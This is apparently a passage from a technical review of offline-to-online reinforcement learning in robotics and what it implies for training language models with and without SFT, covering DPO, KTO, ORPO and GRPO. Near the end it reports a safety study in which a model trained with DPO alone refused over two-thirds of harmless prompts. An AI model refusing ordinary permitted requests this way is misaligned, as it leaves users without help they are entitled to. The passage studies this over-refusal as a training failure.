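1. During its first online attempts, the arm drifts into a position that the recordings don't contain.
2. The value network has no data there and guesses. The position is really worth 0.8, but the estimate is 0.1.
3. The good move that led to this position earned no immediate reward, so its target is now 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.1. Its estimate starts to fall from the correct 0.79.
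4. A worse move with an estimated value of 0.3 soon looks better, and the policy shifts towards it.
5. The changed policy reaches even less familiar positions, where more estimates are wrong. By the time the value network has corrected itself, the policy may no longer be able to insert the peg.

Lee, Seo and colleagues gave an early account of this failure in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021). They trained a simulated running robot on recordings of a moderately skilled one, then continued its training online. When they used only the new experience, the robot's average return (total reward per attempt) dropped from about 4,500 to below 3,000. Sampling at random from the old and new data combined prevented the drop but slowed improvement, because too few of the samples came from the new experience.

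Their remedy combined balanced replay with a pessimistic ensemble. Balanced replay estimates how closely each recorded moment resembles what the current policy does, and trains more often on the closest ones. The pessimistic ensemble averages several value networks, all trained to give low values to actions missing from the recordings. Pessimism mattered most when the recordings were narrow. The robot did about equally well with or without it after training on random movements, which cover many actions. But after training on a mixture of medium and expert runs, its average return without pessimism fell to zero at one point. SFT data is usually similarly narrow.

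### Warm-Start RL

Balanced replay needs the recordings throughout online training, but language-model developers often set their SFT data aside once reinforcement learning begins. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024), Zhou, Peng and colleagues studied the equivalent situation in robot control by keeping the pretrained policy and value network and discarding the recordings.

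The researchers distinguished unlearning, a drop in performance that may reverse, from forgetting, which destroys so much of the pretraining that recovery becomes nearly impossible. In a simulated kitchen where a robot arm has to complete several chores, two standard algorithms fell to almost 0% success and never recovered. A third, Cal-QL, designed for the move from pretraining to online training, fell and then recovered, but had difficulty improving beyond its pretrained level. All three worked as intended when they kept training on the pretraining recordings.

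The value networks fitted the new experience well, but their errors on the old recordings grew, and they grew more the fewer recordings Zhou and colleagues retained. Pessimism contributed to this, because low estimates for unfamiliar actions spread to familiar ones and no recordings remained to correct them. This complicates the advice from Lee and colleagues. Pessimism can keep a policy from shifting too quickly to untested actions, but without the old data it can also make the networks underestimate good actions.

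Zhou and colleagues' solution, Warm-Start RL, begins with a warm-up in which the pretrained policy acts for 5,000 steps without changing and the robot stores what happens. Both networks then train on this and all later experience, using an ordinary online algorithm with no pessimism. The early updates therefore include plenty of data on the rewards that the pretrained policy's own behaviour produces.

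Both the source and the length of the warm-up data mattered. Random actions gave little benefit, and 5,000 moments from the original recordings worked much worse in maze tasks. A warm-up of 1,000 steps was sometimes too short, while 20,000 steps slowed learning in one kitchen task.

Even with the warm-up, performance dipped at first. Keeping the policy frozen for another 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the value network trained did not prevent the dip, which came once the policy started to change. To see whether the policy had lost what it learned in pretraining, Zhou and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the pretrained policy and the current one over the first 50,000 steps in six environments. On states from the recordings, the divergence generally rose with Warm-Start RL and the two older algorithms tested alongside it. On states the robot was now visiting, it rose only slightly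 with Warm-Start RL and stayed much smaller than with the other two.

So the policy kept the behaviour it was using and lost some of the behaviour it wasn't using. That is sensible for a robot that learned to navigate a whole maze and now has to reach one goal. It would be more worrying in an assistant that learned to handle personal questions during SFT and then trained only on mathematics, because the mathematics training wouldn't directly reinforce the earlier behaviour. Zhou and colleagues' measurements also show that a brief fall in reward is poor evidence of forgetting. A fair comparison of language models trained with and without SFT should measure how much each model's behaviour has changed, and on which prompts.

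Across seven simulated tasks, Warm-Start RL generally learned faster and reached higher final performance than the other methods without recordings. The closest alternative, JSRL, lets the pretrained policy start some attempts before the learning policy takes over. JSRL did as well as Warm-Start RL on the robotic-hand tasks but much worse on the maze and kitchen tasks. A fast online learning method with no pretrained policy failed completely on tasks that required a lot of exploration.

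Zhou and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on peg insertion. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 18 minutes of Warm-Start RL, including 11 minutes of warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. SERL, which trained a new policy with the same recordings in its data, succeeded in none after 50 minutes. SERL normally needs more than an hour on this task without human help, so the comparison shows that Warm-Start RL learned much faster, but not whether it would eventually perform better.

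Warm-Start RL also needs a useful pretrained policy to start from. In a task where a robotic hand moves a ball to a target, the pretrained policy had a success rate of almost 0%, and Warm-Start RL did not improve on it.

### Starting from imitation alone

Pure imitation is a closer match for SFT than Warm-Start RL is, because it produces only a policy, while Warm-Start RL also starts with a value network from offline training. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*, found that pairing a good policy with a randomly initialised value network made the policy lose its skill. They fixed this by first freezing the policy, running it with occasional random actions, and training a new value network on the results. Policies pretrained by imitation then recovered quickly from a smaller drop in performance and reached high success rates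 on three manipulation tasks.

They also tried to remove the initial dip by adding an imitation term to online training, which kept the policy close to behaviour in its stored experience. This eliminated the dip but could limit the policy's final performance. When the term covered only the most recent 20,000 steps, performance rose faster at first but crashed later.

Robot models that act on vision and language resemble language models more closely. They are broadly pretrained, take camera images and written instructions as input, and output movements. In *FORCE*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two such models, Octo and π0, in three stages. They first trained each policy offline on expert demonstrations, then ran a warm-up that mixed the demonstrations with the policy's own attempts. Finally, they trained the policy online, using a value network to select actions worth imitating.

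FORCE with Octo succeeded 82.3% of the time on average across six simulated tasks, compared with 71.1% for the best earlier method. On a real robot, the average success rate across six tasks rose from 48.3% before online training to 98.3% after, while a policy trained only by imitation succeeded 45.0% of the time. The number of steps needed to finish a task fell from about 115 to 39.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the warm-up, performance fell at the start of online training, and the policy needed 28,000 steps instead of 18,000 to reach 80% success at stacking a cube. This supports the idea that a poorly prepared value network causes much of the early damage, even in a large pretrained model. The real-robot results can't isolate the warm-up's effect, though, because FORCE also kept its demonstrations and selected its training actions.

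### When to protect the policy and when to protect the data

Warm-Start RL discards the recordings and does well in a maze, but a method that keeps them and trains a new policy does much better on the ball-moving task. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting which approach will work by comparing the average returns of the pretrained policy and the recordings before online training. It says online training should then protect whichever has the higher return, while leaving the policy enough flexibility to improve.

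The robot-control experiments covered 21 combinations of task and dataset, with three pretraining methods for each, giving 63 settings. In each setting, the experiments compared the better of two methods that protect the pretrained policy with the better of two that keep training on the recordings.

| Before online training | Prediction | Settings | Matches |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The policy is better | Protecting the policy works better | 32 | 24 |
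| The recordings are better | Training on the recordings works better | 23 | 19 |
| The two are about equal | Both approaches work about equally well | 8 | 2 |

The prediction matched 45 of the 63 results, or 71%. The approach predicted to do worse clearly won in only three settings. Always predicting that protecting the policy would win would have been right 27 times, so the rule is informative. It did poorly in the eight settings where the two sources were about equal, but in six of them the average gap between approaches was below 0.1 on the normalised score.

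Flexibility mattered most when the policy was weak and online training was long. When the recordings were better than the policy, erasing the pretrained network and starting again with the recordings beat continuing from that network in 13 of 23 settings. When the policy was better, a warm-up beat continued pessimistic training in 27 of 32 settings, because pessimism reduced the early loss but limited later improvement. Pessimism helped mainly when the policy was already close to the best possible.

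Policies trained by imitation often performed worse than the recordings they copied. In Li and colleagues' figures, 11 of the 21 imitation-trained policies scored clearly below their recordings, 5 scored about the same and 5 scored clearly higher. In one maze task, about one recorded attempt in ten reached the goal, but the policy trained to imitate them never did. Two offline reinforcement-learning methods trained on the same recordings reached it 25% and 35% of the time. Small imitation errors accumulate over a long task, and averaging over attempts of mixed quality can produce a policy that never completes it.

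The corresponding test for a language model would be to score the demonstrations and the SFT model's own answers with the same judge. If the demonstrations score much higher, the SFT model has learned only part of what they contain, and continuing to train on them during reinforcement learning may help more than keeping the policy close to the SFT model. This is only a hypothesis, because Li and colleagues tested no language models.

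### Skills that online training doesn't reach

A policy can lose a skill even without a bad value estimate, because training changes the network before the skill is needed. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides the states of a task into those close to the start and those the robot reaches only after mastering the earlier ones. While the policy learns the early part, it doesn't practice the later part, and changes to shared parameters can damage skills it already had.

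Wołczyk and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm a task in four stages: hammering a nail, pushing an object, pulling out a bolt and pushing an object around a wall. Its pretrained policy could already do the last two stages. Ordinary online training destroyed those skills while the arm was learning the first two, and the run ended up almost indistinguishable from one without pretraining. When the researchers regularly retrained the policy on its old behaviour in the later stages, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time.

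An experiment in NetHack, a dungeon game with many levels, more closely resembles language-model training. The pretrained policy had learned by imitating a rule-based program over 115 billion game steps, but it rarely got past the first level. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse. Adding a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy raised its score from about 5,000 points to over 10,000.

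The KL penalty protected only some of the skills. Wołczyk and colleagues calculated it on states that the current policy visited, and early in training the policy never reached the game's deeper Sokoban puzzles, so its ability to solve them declined. Replaying the expert's own states preserved that ability because it kept the puzzles in the training data. The penalty failed completely on the four-stage robot task, where it held the policy to its pretrained behaviour in early stages that the policy hadn't yet learned.

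Language-model developers usually calculate the KL penalty on the prompts they use for reinforcement learning, so it directly restrains the model only on those kinds of prompts. If a model learned when to refuse during SFT and later training contains only coding tasks, the penalty won't directly limit changes in when it refuses. Developers therefore have a reason to include varied conversations in later training, even when their main goal is better code.

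### When long training damages the ability to learn

A network may also become less able to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, in which performance on old tasks gets worse. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, 2024) demonstrated loss of plasticity with a simulated ant-like robot that had to walk forwards. They trained the robot with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI also used for InstructGPT.

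The robot improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt, although neither the task nor the floor's friction had changed. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they almost never activated, and its weights had kept growing. Penalising large weights reduced the damage. Combining a slight penalty on large weights with random resets of a tiny fraction of little-used units throughout training worked better overall.

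*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reproduced policy collapse in several simulated robot environments but found none in others. In the runs where performance declined, each update moved the policy further from its previous version, as measured by an approximate KL divergence. Capping the size of the network's weights kept these changes small and let performance continue to improve.

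The ant started with random weights, so its collapse late in training doesn't show that a warm start is harmful. Pretraining may still reduce a network's plasticity, which would help explain why erasing weak pretrained networks often worked in Li and colleagues' experiments. Erasing a language model would also destroy its knowledge of language, so the nearest equivalent is to discard the SFT weights and return to the base model. But Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive, and developers can't work out how much SFT is too much from the point at which a small robot network collapses.

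### Testing the analogy with language models

Like a robot, a language model chooses actions one after another. Its state is the prompt and everything it has written so far, and its action is the next token. During SFT it continues text that somebody else wrote, while during reinforcement learning it continues its own. If it makes a questionable assumption in the second line, every later line starts from a state that the demonstrations may never have contained. A robot faces a similar shift when it drifts away from its recordings.

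The value-network problem can also occur in language models. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, used PPO to train models that reason at length before answering. Following common practice, they initialised the value network from a reward model. But a reward model learns to score finished answers, and it gave lower scores to unfinished ones. Early tokens therefore received too much credit, the models being trained learned to write shorter answers, and their mathematics performance fell soon after training began.

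Their solution closely resembles the robot warm-up. Before starting reinforcement learning, they sampled answers from a fixed policy, such as the SFT model, and trained the value network on the rewards those answers earned. They also changed how the final reward reached earlier tokens. Together, the two changes raised the score on the AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, from 5.6 to 49.0, and removing either one hurt performance. Training for these models usually begins with SFT already, so a good starting policy doesn't prevent this failure if the value network is wrong.

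The analogy is weaker for GRPO, which has no learned value network, so a faulty estimate of future reward can't start the downward spiral. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how GRPO training can still stall when the sampled answers lose their variety (entropy collapse). DPO has no value network either. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of recorded comparisons, and the model generates no answers of its own during training, so the consequences of its mistakes may not appear until people use it.

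The analogy is also weaker because language-model training often includes a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, while many of the robot methods that failed had no such constraint. The NetHack results suggest that this penalty can prevent some forgetting, at least of skills the policy still uses during training.

### A base model is already a warm start

The robot experiments that start from random weights are a poor guide to skipping SFT, because a base model has already learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning on a base model still has a warm start, though a broader one than SFT would provide.

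A robot experiment closer to skipping supervised fine-tuning would pretrain a policy on very varied recordings, then train one copy on expert demonstrations before putting it online and put another copy online immediately. None of these robot studies made that comparison. FORCE started from broadly pretrained models but always trained them on expert demonstrations before online training.

The robot results suggest where a base model would have trouble. If developers use PPO with a value network trained only on answers from SFT models, the network's early estimates may be worse for a base model's answers, so warming it up on those answers first would be a sensible precaution. With GRPO and a program that checks the answers, this problem largely disappears, and the main concern is whether the base model succeeds often enough to learn.

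## Experiments that train base models directly on preferences

Several groups have trained language models on preferences with and without SFT, and the results depend heavily on the method. DPO usually turns a base model into a poor assistant. KTO, a related method, can do about as well without SFT as with it. Reinforcement learning against a reward model has turned base models into assistants that score higher on chat tests than the assistants made by the base models' own developers.

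DPO and KTO are normally offline methods, which learn from recorded answers, while online methods score new answers that the model writes during training.

Nearly all of these experiments measure how good the answers look to a judge, usually another language model. One includes a test of truthfulness and one measures safety, but none compares the opinions of the resulting models. This gap is serious because preference training after SFT seems to leave a model's opinions largely unchanged, and a model that skips SFT may get its opinions from another source.

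### What the DPO loss leaves out

For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*, DPO's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Δ_w and Δ_l measure how much more likely the preferred and rejected answers have become since training began. Both start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference between Δ_w and Δ_l.

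The loss can therefore fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer's log-probability drops by 10 and the rejected answer's drops by 30. The difference between the drops is 20, so the loss falls to 0.13. But the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred answer than before training. The lost probability has gone to other text, which may be worse than either recorded answer.

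Anything the two answers share also tends to cancel out of the DPO loss. If both end with a stop marker, an update that raises the marker's log-probability by 3 in each answer leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The same update would lower the SFT loss on the preferred answer by 3.

DPO teaches a model what distinguishes a good assistant's answer from a mediocre one, but does little to teach it what the two have in common. This matters little after SFT, because the model can already answer and stop. A base model, however, may assign a very low probability to both recorded answers, since an assistant wrote both.

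The cancellation follows from the formula. The experiments measured the failures below but not their cause, so it is an inference that the cancellation causes them. Real updates also don't cancel perfectly, because the text before the stop marker differs between the two answers.

### Rambling after DPO alone

The best-known comparison is now mostly of historical interest, because it used early base models. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The preference data combined three public collections of human judgments. The SFT data was a subset of the preferred answers in that same data, so SFT added no text that preference training alone would have lacked. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the recorded preferred answers, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

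Ethayarajh and colleagues found that models trained with DPO but without SFT tended to ramble and invent entire conversations. Their answers became much longer, while KTO without SFT kept the average length roughly the same. KTO alone also beat DPO alone on all three Llama models, with statistically significant gaps at 7 and 30 billion parameters. At 13 and 30 billion, it performed about as well as SFT followed by KTO. No other method they tested could do without SFT in this way.

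The Pythia models showed no significant difference between KTO and DPO. This is weak evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter for small models, because preference training added almost nothing to SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

A later run used Llama-3 8B and UltraFeedback, a set of model-written answers that GPT-4 had scored:

| Training | AlpacaEval (chat) | BBH (reasoning) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
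|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KTO alone | 11.25 | 65.26 | 57.92 |
| SFT, then KTO | 10.59 | 65.15 | 60.20 |
| KTO on Meta's own instruct model | 18.86 | 64.28 | 76.42 |

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the 0.66-point advantage of skipping SFT amounts to about five prompts and could easily be chance. The two runs also used different values of β. Both scored far below the last row, which had the benefit of Meta's own post-training. KTO could therefore replace this particular SFT stage, but not a developer's full training process.

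### How KTO differs

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. It needs no pairs, only answers labelled desirable or undesirable. For each answer, it calculates how much likelier the answer has become and compares that with a reference point, *z*₀:

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad z_0 = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

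$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default, and λ_y is whichever of them applies to the answer.

The reference point, *z*₀, keeps the model from scoring well through crude changes. Suppose β is 0.1 and a desirable answer's log-probability has risen by 20. If the model has otherwise barely changed and *z*₀ is near zero, the answer's value is 0.88. If the model has changed so much that *z*₀ is also 20, the value is only 0.5, the same as before training. Calculating *z*₀ exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch and averaging the change in those answers'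 log-probabilities. If the average is negative, KTO uses zero.

KTO also depends on what happens to each answer separately. Here are three ways for a model to widen the gap between two answers by 20, with β at 0.1 and *z*₀ held at zero:

| Change in log-probability | Change in SFT loss | DPO loss | KTO loss, both answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Preferred up 10, rejected down 10 | −10 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
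| Preferred unchanged, rejected down 20 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Preferred down 10, rejected down 30 | +10 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

DPO gives all three the same loss, while KTO's loss is lowest when the preferred answer becomes more likely.

The derivatives of the two losses measure how hard each pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down. At the start, with *z*₀ at zero, the two pushes are equal in both losses. They stay equal throughout in DPO. But in the bottom row of the table, KTO pushes the preferred answer up more than four times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down, because the rejected answer is already so unlikely that its term has levelled off.

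When KTO raises the probability of a desirable answer, its update is the SFT update multiplied by a changing weight. KTO therefore includes a kind of imitation, so its success without an SFT stage doesn't show that a model can do without imitating good answers.

This probably explains part of why KTO avoids rambling, but Ethayarajh and colleagues didn't test it on a base model. In one experiment they removed the reference point, which lowered scores by 3.6 points on BBH and 4.0 on GSM8K, but that run started from an SFT model.

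*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* also proves that when raters disagree, DPO can produce a model that favors the answer most of them reject. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and β is 0.1. DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference policy writes B a hundred times as often as A, the trained model will still write B more often. A KTO update with equal weights on desirable and undesirable answers raises A relative to B. A base model seems more likely than an SFT model to favor the worse answer this strongly, so DPO is at greater risk of this problem when it uses a base model as the reference.

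### Poor conversation, good test scores

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison of four offline methods on Mistral-7B. Besides DPO and KTO, they tested IPO and CPO. IPO trains the gap between Δ_w and Δ_l towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely. CPO drops the reference policy and adds the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer. They trained their SFT model on UltraChat, a set of dialogues written by GPT-3.5, and used about 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback for preference training.

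On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations out of ten, DPO and IPO without SFT did worse than SFT alone. KTO and CPO scored about as well without the SFT stage as with it. CPO's result is weak evidence about skipping imitation, since its loss includes SFT.

Other tests gave a very different picture:

| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT only | 26.8 | 43.7 | 60.9 |
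| SFT, then DPO | 30.6 | 44.8 | 59.9 |
| DPO alone | 36.0 | 51.2 | 63.1 |
| SFT, then IPO | 31.3 | 41.4 | 59.9 |
| IPO alone | 19.9 | 52.3 | 62.4 |
| SFT, then KTO | 34.7 | 45.9 | 59.5 |
| KTO alone | 42.2 | 53.0 | 62.3 |
| SFT, then CPO | 27.9 | 45.1 | 59.1 |
| CPO alone | 34.2 | 50.0 | 62.6 |

Every method scored higher without SFT, except IPO in mathematics. A base model trained directly with DPO conversed poorly but did better on knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics than the version that had SFT first.

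The format of the tests explains much of this contrast, because it lets a base model show what it knows even if it lacks the habits of an assistant. MMLU and this version of TruthfulQA compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, so the score doesn't depend on whether the model would stop generating text after answering. For GSM8K, the prompt included five worked examples, which show the model how to lay out a solution.

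The TruthfulQA gap of 5 to 11 points is the closest this study comes to measuring values, but it doesn't establish that SFT makes models less truthful. Without scores for Mistral-7B before fine-tuning, it is unclear whether SFT lowered truthfulness or preference training raised it more easily from a base model. When Saeidi and colleagues applied the same four methods to Mistral's official instruct model, the scores were higher still, from 64 to 68, so the UltraChat dialogues may have been poor training material for this test. TruthfulQA also tests whether a model can recognise true statements in a list, not whether it will tell a user something unwelcome.

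### ORPO and the 2026 comparison

ORPO, like CPO, adds a preference term to the SFT loss. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* gives the full loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1 - p_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1 - p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

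Here *p*_θ is the model's average probability per token (a geometric mean), so long answers don't get low scores just for being long. Suppose the average is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one. The SFT term is 0.69. The odds are 1 and 0.67, which makes the preference term 0.51 before weighting. With λ at 0.1, a common setting, the total loss is 0.74, and more than 90% of it comes from the SFT term. So ORPO continually trains a base model to write complete, well-formed answers, including the stop marker.

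The 2026 paper compared SFT and off-the-shelf starting points for models ranging from DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) to Llama-3.1-8B. It found that ORPO depends less than DPO on an SFT stage, which agrees with the older results. However, its main scores come from models that began with SFT, so they don't show how many points DPO or ORPO loses without it. ORPO also used about 20% more computation than DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, which offsets some of the computation saved by skipping SFT.

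The paper also introduces a method called COALA. COALA freezes the language model and trains a small network on top of it, so it does not address how SFT and preference training change the model itself.

Its sample outputs from Llama-8B without prior SFT reveal more about character. One prompt is the unfinished sentence "After watching the film, I felt". The DPO model begins by congratulating someone on being moved by the film, but refers to that person as "I". It seems to mix finishing a reviewer's sentence with replying to a user as an assistant. The ORPO model replies as an assistant throughout. These are single examples, but they show confusion about persona that a helpfulness score could fail to reflect.

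SFT didn't guarantee clean behaviour either. After explaining what glucose does, the model trained only with SFT began writing the student's next question. It had been trained on whole conversations between a student and a tutor, and had apparently learned to continue the conversation as well as answer. All the sampled answers had the same length limit, so they can't show which models would have continued past it.

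### Tool use

Tool use is a good test of the idea that DPO neglects what both answers share, because a tool call has to follow an exact format. For *DiaTool-DPO*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) built pairs of dialogues that differed in what the assistant did next. If a user asked for a booking without giving a date, the assistant asked for the date in the preferred dialogue, but made one up and called the tool in the rejected one. Other pairs taught the model not to ask needless questions, or to decline when no available tool could handle the request.

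Jung and colleagues, who work at the Korean company Kakao, tested two of its models on a Korean benchmark:

| Model and training | Makes a correct tool call | Asks for missing information | Declines when no tool fits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B, DPO alone | 31% | 83% | 61% |
| 8B, SFT alone | 90% | 69% | 91% |
| 8B, SFT then DPO | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| 3.1B, DPO alone | 36% | 53% | 39% |
| 3.1B, SFT alone | 77% | 75% | 83% |
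| 3.1B, SFT then DPO | 74% | 83% | 83% |

With DPO alone, the 8B model asked for missing information just as often as it did with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but it made a correct call less than a third of the time. Many of the preferred and rejected dialogues contained well-formed calls, so the model could learn when to make a call without learning how to write one. Jung and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to a lack of tool-calling skills.

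In a separate test, Jung and colleagues found that DPO worked better than additional SFT. They took a Llama model that had already had SFT and gave it another round on the preferred dialogues. It asked for missing information more often, up from 64% of the time to 81%, but its correct calls fell from 84% to 46%, apparently because it had learned to ask questions even when it had all the information it needed. DPO on the same data raised the rate of appropriate questions to 92%, with correct calls at 86%.

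Each figure comes from a single run. The results table labels the starting models "Instruct", so they may already have had some general SFT, and the experiment may have skipped only SFT for tool use. Even so, the failure was large. Llama-3-8B did far worse with DPO alone, making correct calls 3% of the time, but this result is hard to interpret because the model also handled Korean poorly without SFT.

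### Safety training with and without SFT

*Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) measured safety directly in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. The starting model, SEA-Lion, was an instruct model for Southeast Asian languages and had no explicit safety training. Because it had already learned to be an assistant, skipping SFT here meant skipping only the imitation of safe answers.

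For prompts built from toxic forum posts, the preferred answer was a refusal written by GPT-4o and the rejected answer was SEA-Lion's own. For harmless prompts, there was only SEA-Lion's original answer. KTO could use both kinds of data, but DPO needs pairs, so it saw only prompts that the model should refuse. Lim and colleagues then tested the models on 12,500 unsafe prompts and 12,500 harmless ones, as well as on TOXIGEN, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups:

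| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | Toxic answers on TOXIGEN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 19.5% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| KTO alone | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% | 9.4% |
| DPO alone | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% | 6.1% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% | 5.5% |

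The model trained with DPO alone refused more than two-thirds of harmless prompts, so it had not learned when refusal was appropriate. Most of this over-refusal came from the data rather than the missing SFT stage. When Lim and colleagues ran KTO after SFT on the unsafe prompts alone, the model also refused 30.6% of harmless requests. Still, putting SFT before DPO cut wrongful refusals from 69.4% to 24.0%, which is a large practical benefit.

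KTO alone had the lowest toxicity rate, but this doesn't show that it was the safest, because the refusal and toxicity measurements overlap. The SFT model refused 98.5% of unsafe prompts and gave toxic answers to 9.8%. These add up to 108.3%, so the automatic classifiers must have counted at least 8.3% of its answers as both refusals and toxic. Some refusals may have repeated the offensive language they were objecting to. KTO alone refused 76.5% of unsafe prompts, which suggests that it left the model less consistent, even if most of its other answers weren't toxic.

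SFT also helped KTO's safety training carry over to TOXIGEN, which isn't in Singlish. There, KTO alone halved the starting model's toxicity, while SFT followed by KTO cut it by about 70%. Adding SFT to DPO made almost no difference.

Training was less smooth without SFT. With KTO alone, the KL divergence from the starting model spiked, while rewards on unsafe examples declined. The KL divergence did not spike when SFT came first. Lim and colleagues suggest that the spike led the model to favour the desirable examples and learn too little from the undesirable ones.

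Another of their results casts doubt on that explanation. Their variant KTO-S, which changes how the reference point enters the loss, reduced the swings in KL divergence. If the spike had caused the lower refusal rate, KTO-S should have raised that rate, but it stayed at about 75%. Part of the spike may also depend on how far KTO has to move the model from its reference. An SFT model already gives the desirable answers a high probability, so KTO needs to move less far when that model is the reference. Ethayarajh and colleagues had noted that the estimated KL divergence quickly approaches zero when SFT and KTO use the same desirable answers.

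SFT improved safety but slightly lowered scores on general ability tests. SEA-Lion's scores fell by an average of 2.9% after SFT but rose by 2.1% after KTO alone. In the Mistral experiments, models without SFT also did better on most academic tests.

### Online reinforcement learning from base models

Offline methods can't correct a fault that appears only in the model's own outputs. If a base model starts rambling halfway through training, the recorded preference pairs may not include that mistake. An online method samples the rambling answer, gives it a low score and makes it less likely.

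Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B without SFT. They gave each model a fixed instruction to plan its response before answering, then trained it with GRPO on about 7,500 requests from real users. The model wrote eight answers to each request, and a reward model trained on preferences scored the final answers but not the planning. Other runs began with SFT on about 6,000 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

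Each chat figure below is the average of scores on three benchmarks, one of which is scored from −100 to 100. The overall figures also cover creative writing, factual recall, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Training | Llama, chat | Llama, overall | Qwen, chat | Qwen, overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | −28.7 | 1.4 | −20.8 | 10.6 |
| Official instruct model | 10.1 | 30.8 | 23.1 | 35.0 |
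| GRPO without SFT | 15.6 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 36.4 |
| SFT only | 11.5 | 31.2 | 18.8 | 33.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 35.4 | 42.1 | 34.7 | 40.2 |

Both base models gained more than 40 points on chat and beat the official instruct models by more than 5 points. Meta had trained its instruct model on over 25 million examples. These results are the strongest evidence so far that a base model can become a capable general assistant without SFT.

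Planning before answering accounts for the lead over the official models. In matching runs without planning, the base models trained with GRPO scored 9.8 for Llama and 23.5 for Qwen, nearly the same as the official instruct models, which also answered without planning.

SFT still helped a great deal, especially with Llama. Skipping it lowered Llama's chat score by 20 points and Qwen's by only 6. The Qwen base model was already better at chat, which fits the idea that SFT matters less when a model has learned more of an assistant's habits in pretraining. On one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, Qwen scored 54.0 with or without SFT.

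The quality of the reward model mattered about as much as SFT did. When Bhaskar and colleagues switched to a weaker reward model, the Llama model that started with SFT fell from 35.4 to 14.8 on chat, slightly below the model that skipped SFT but used the better reward model. A weak reward model could harm a base model even more, because a base model has to learn nearly everything about being an assistant from the reward, but they didn't test a base model with the weaker reward model.

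Results with other algorithms were much less encouraging. For DPO, Bhaskar and colleagues had the starting model write several answers to each prompt and built pairs from them. Starting from the base models, with planning, this scored only −21.1 on chat for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. After SFT, the same method scored 21.7 and 25.7.

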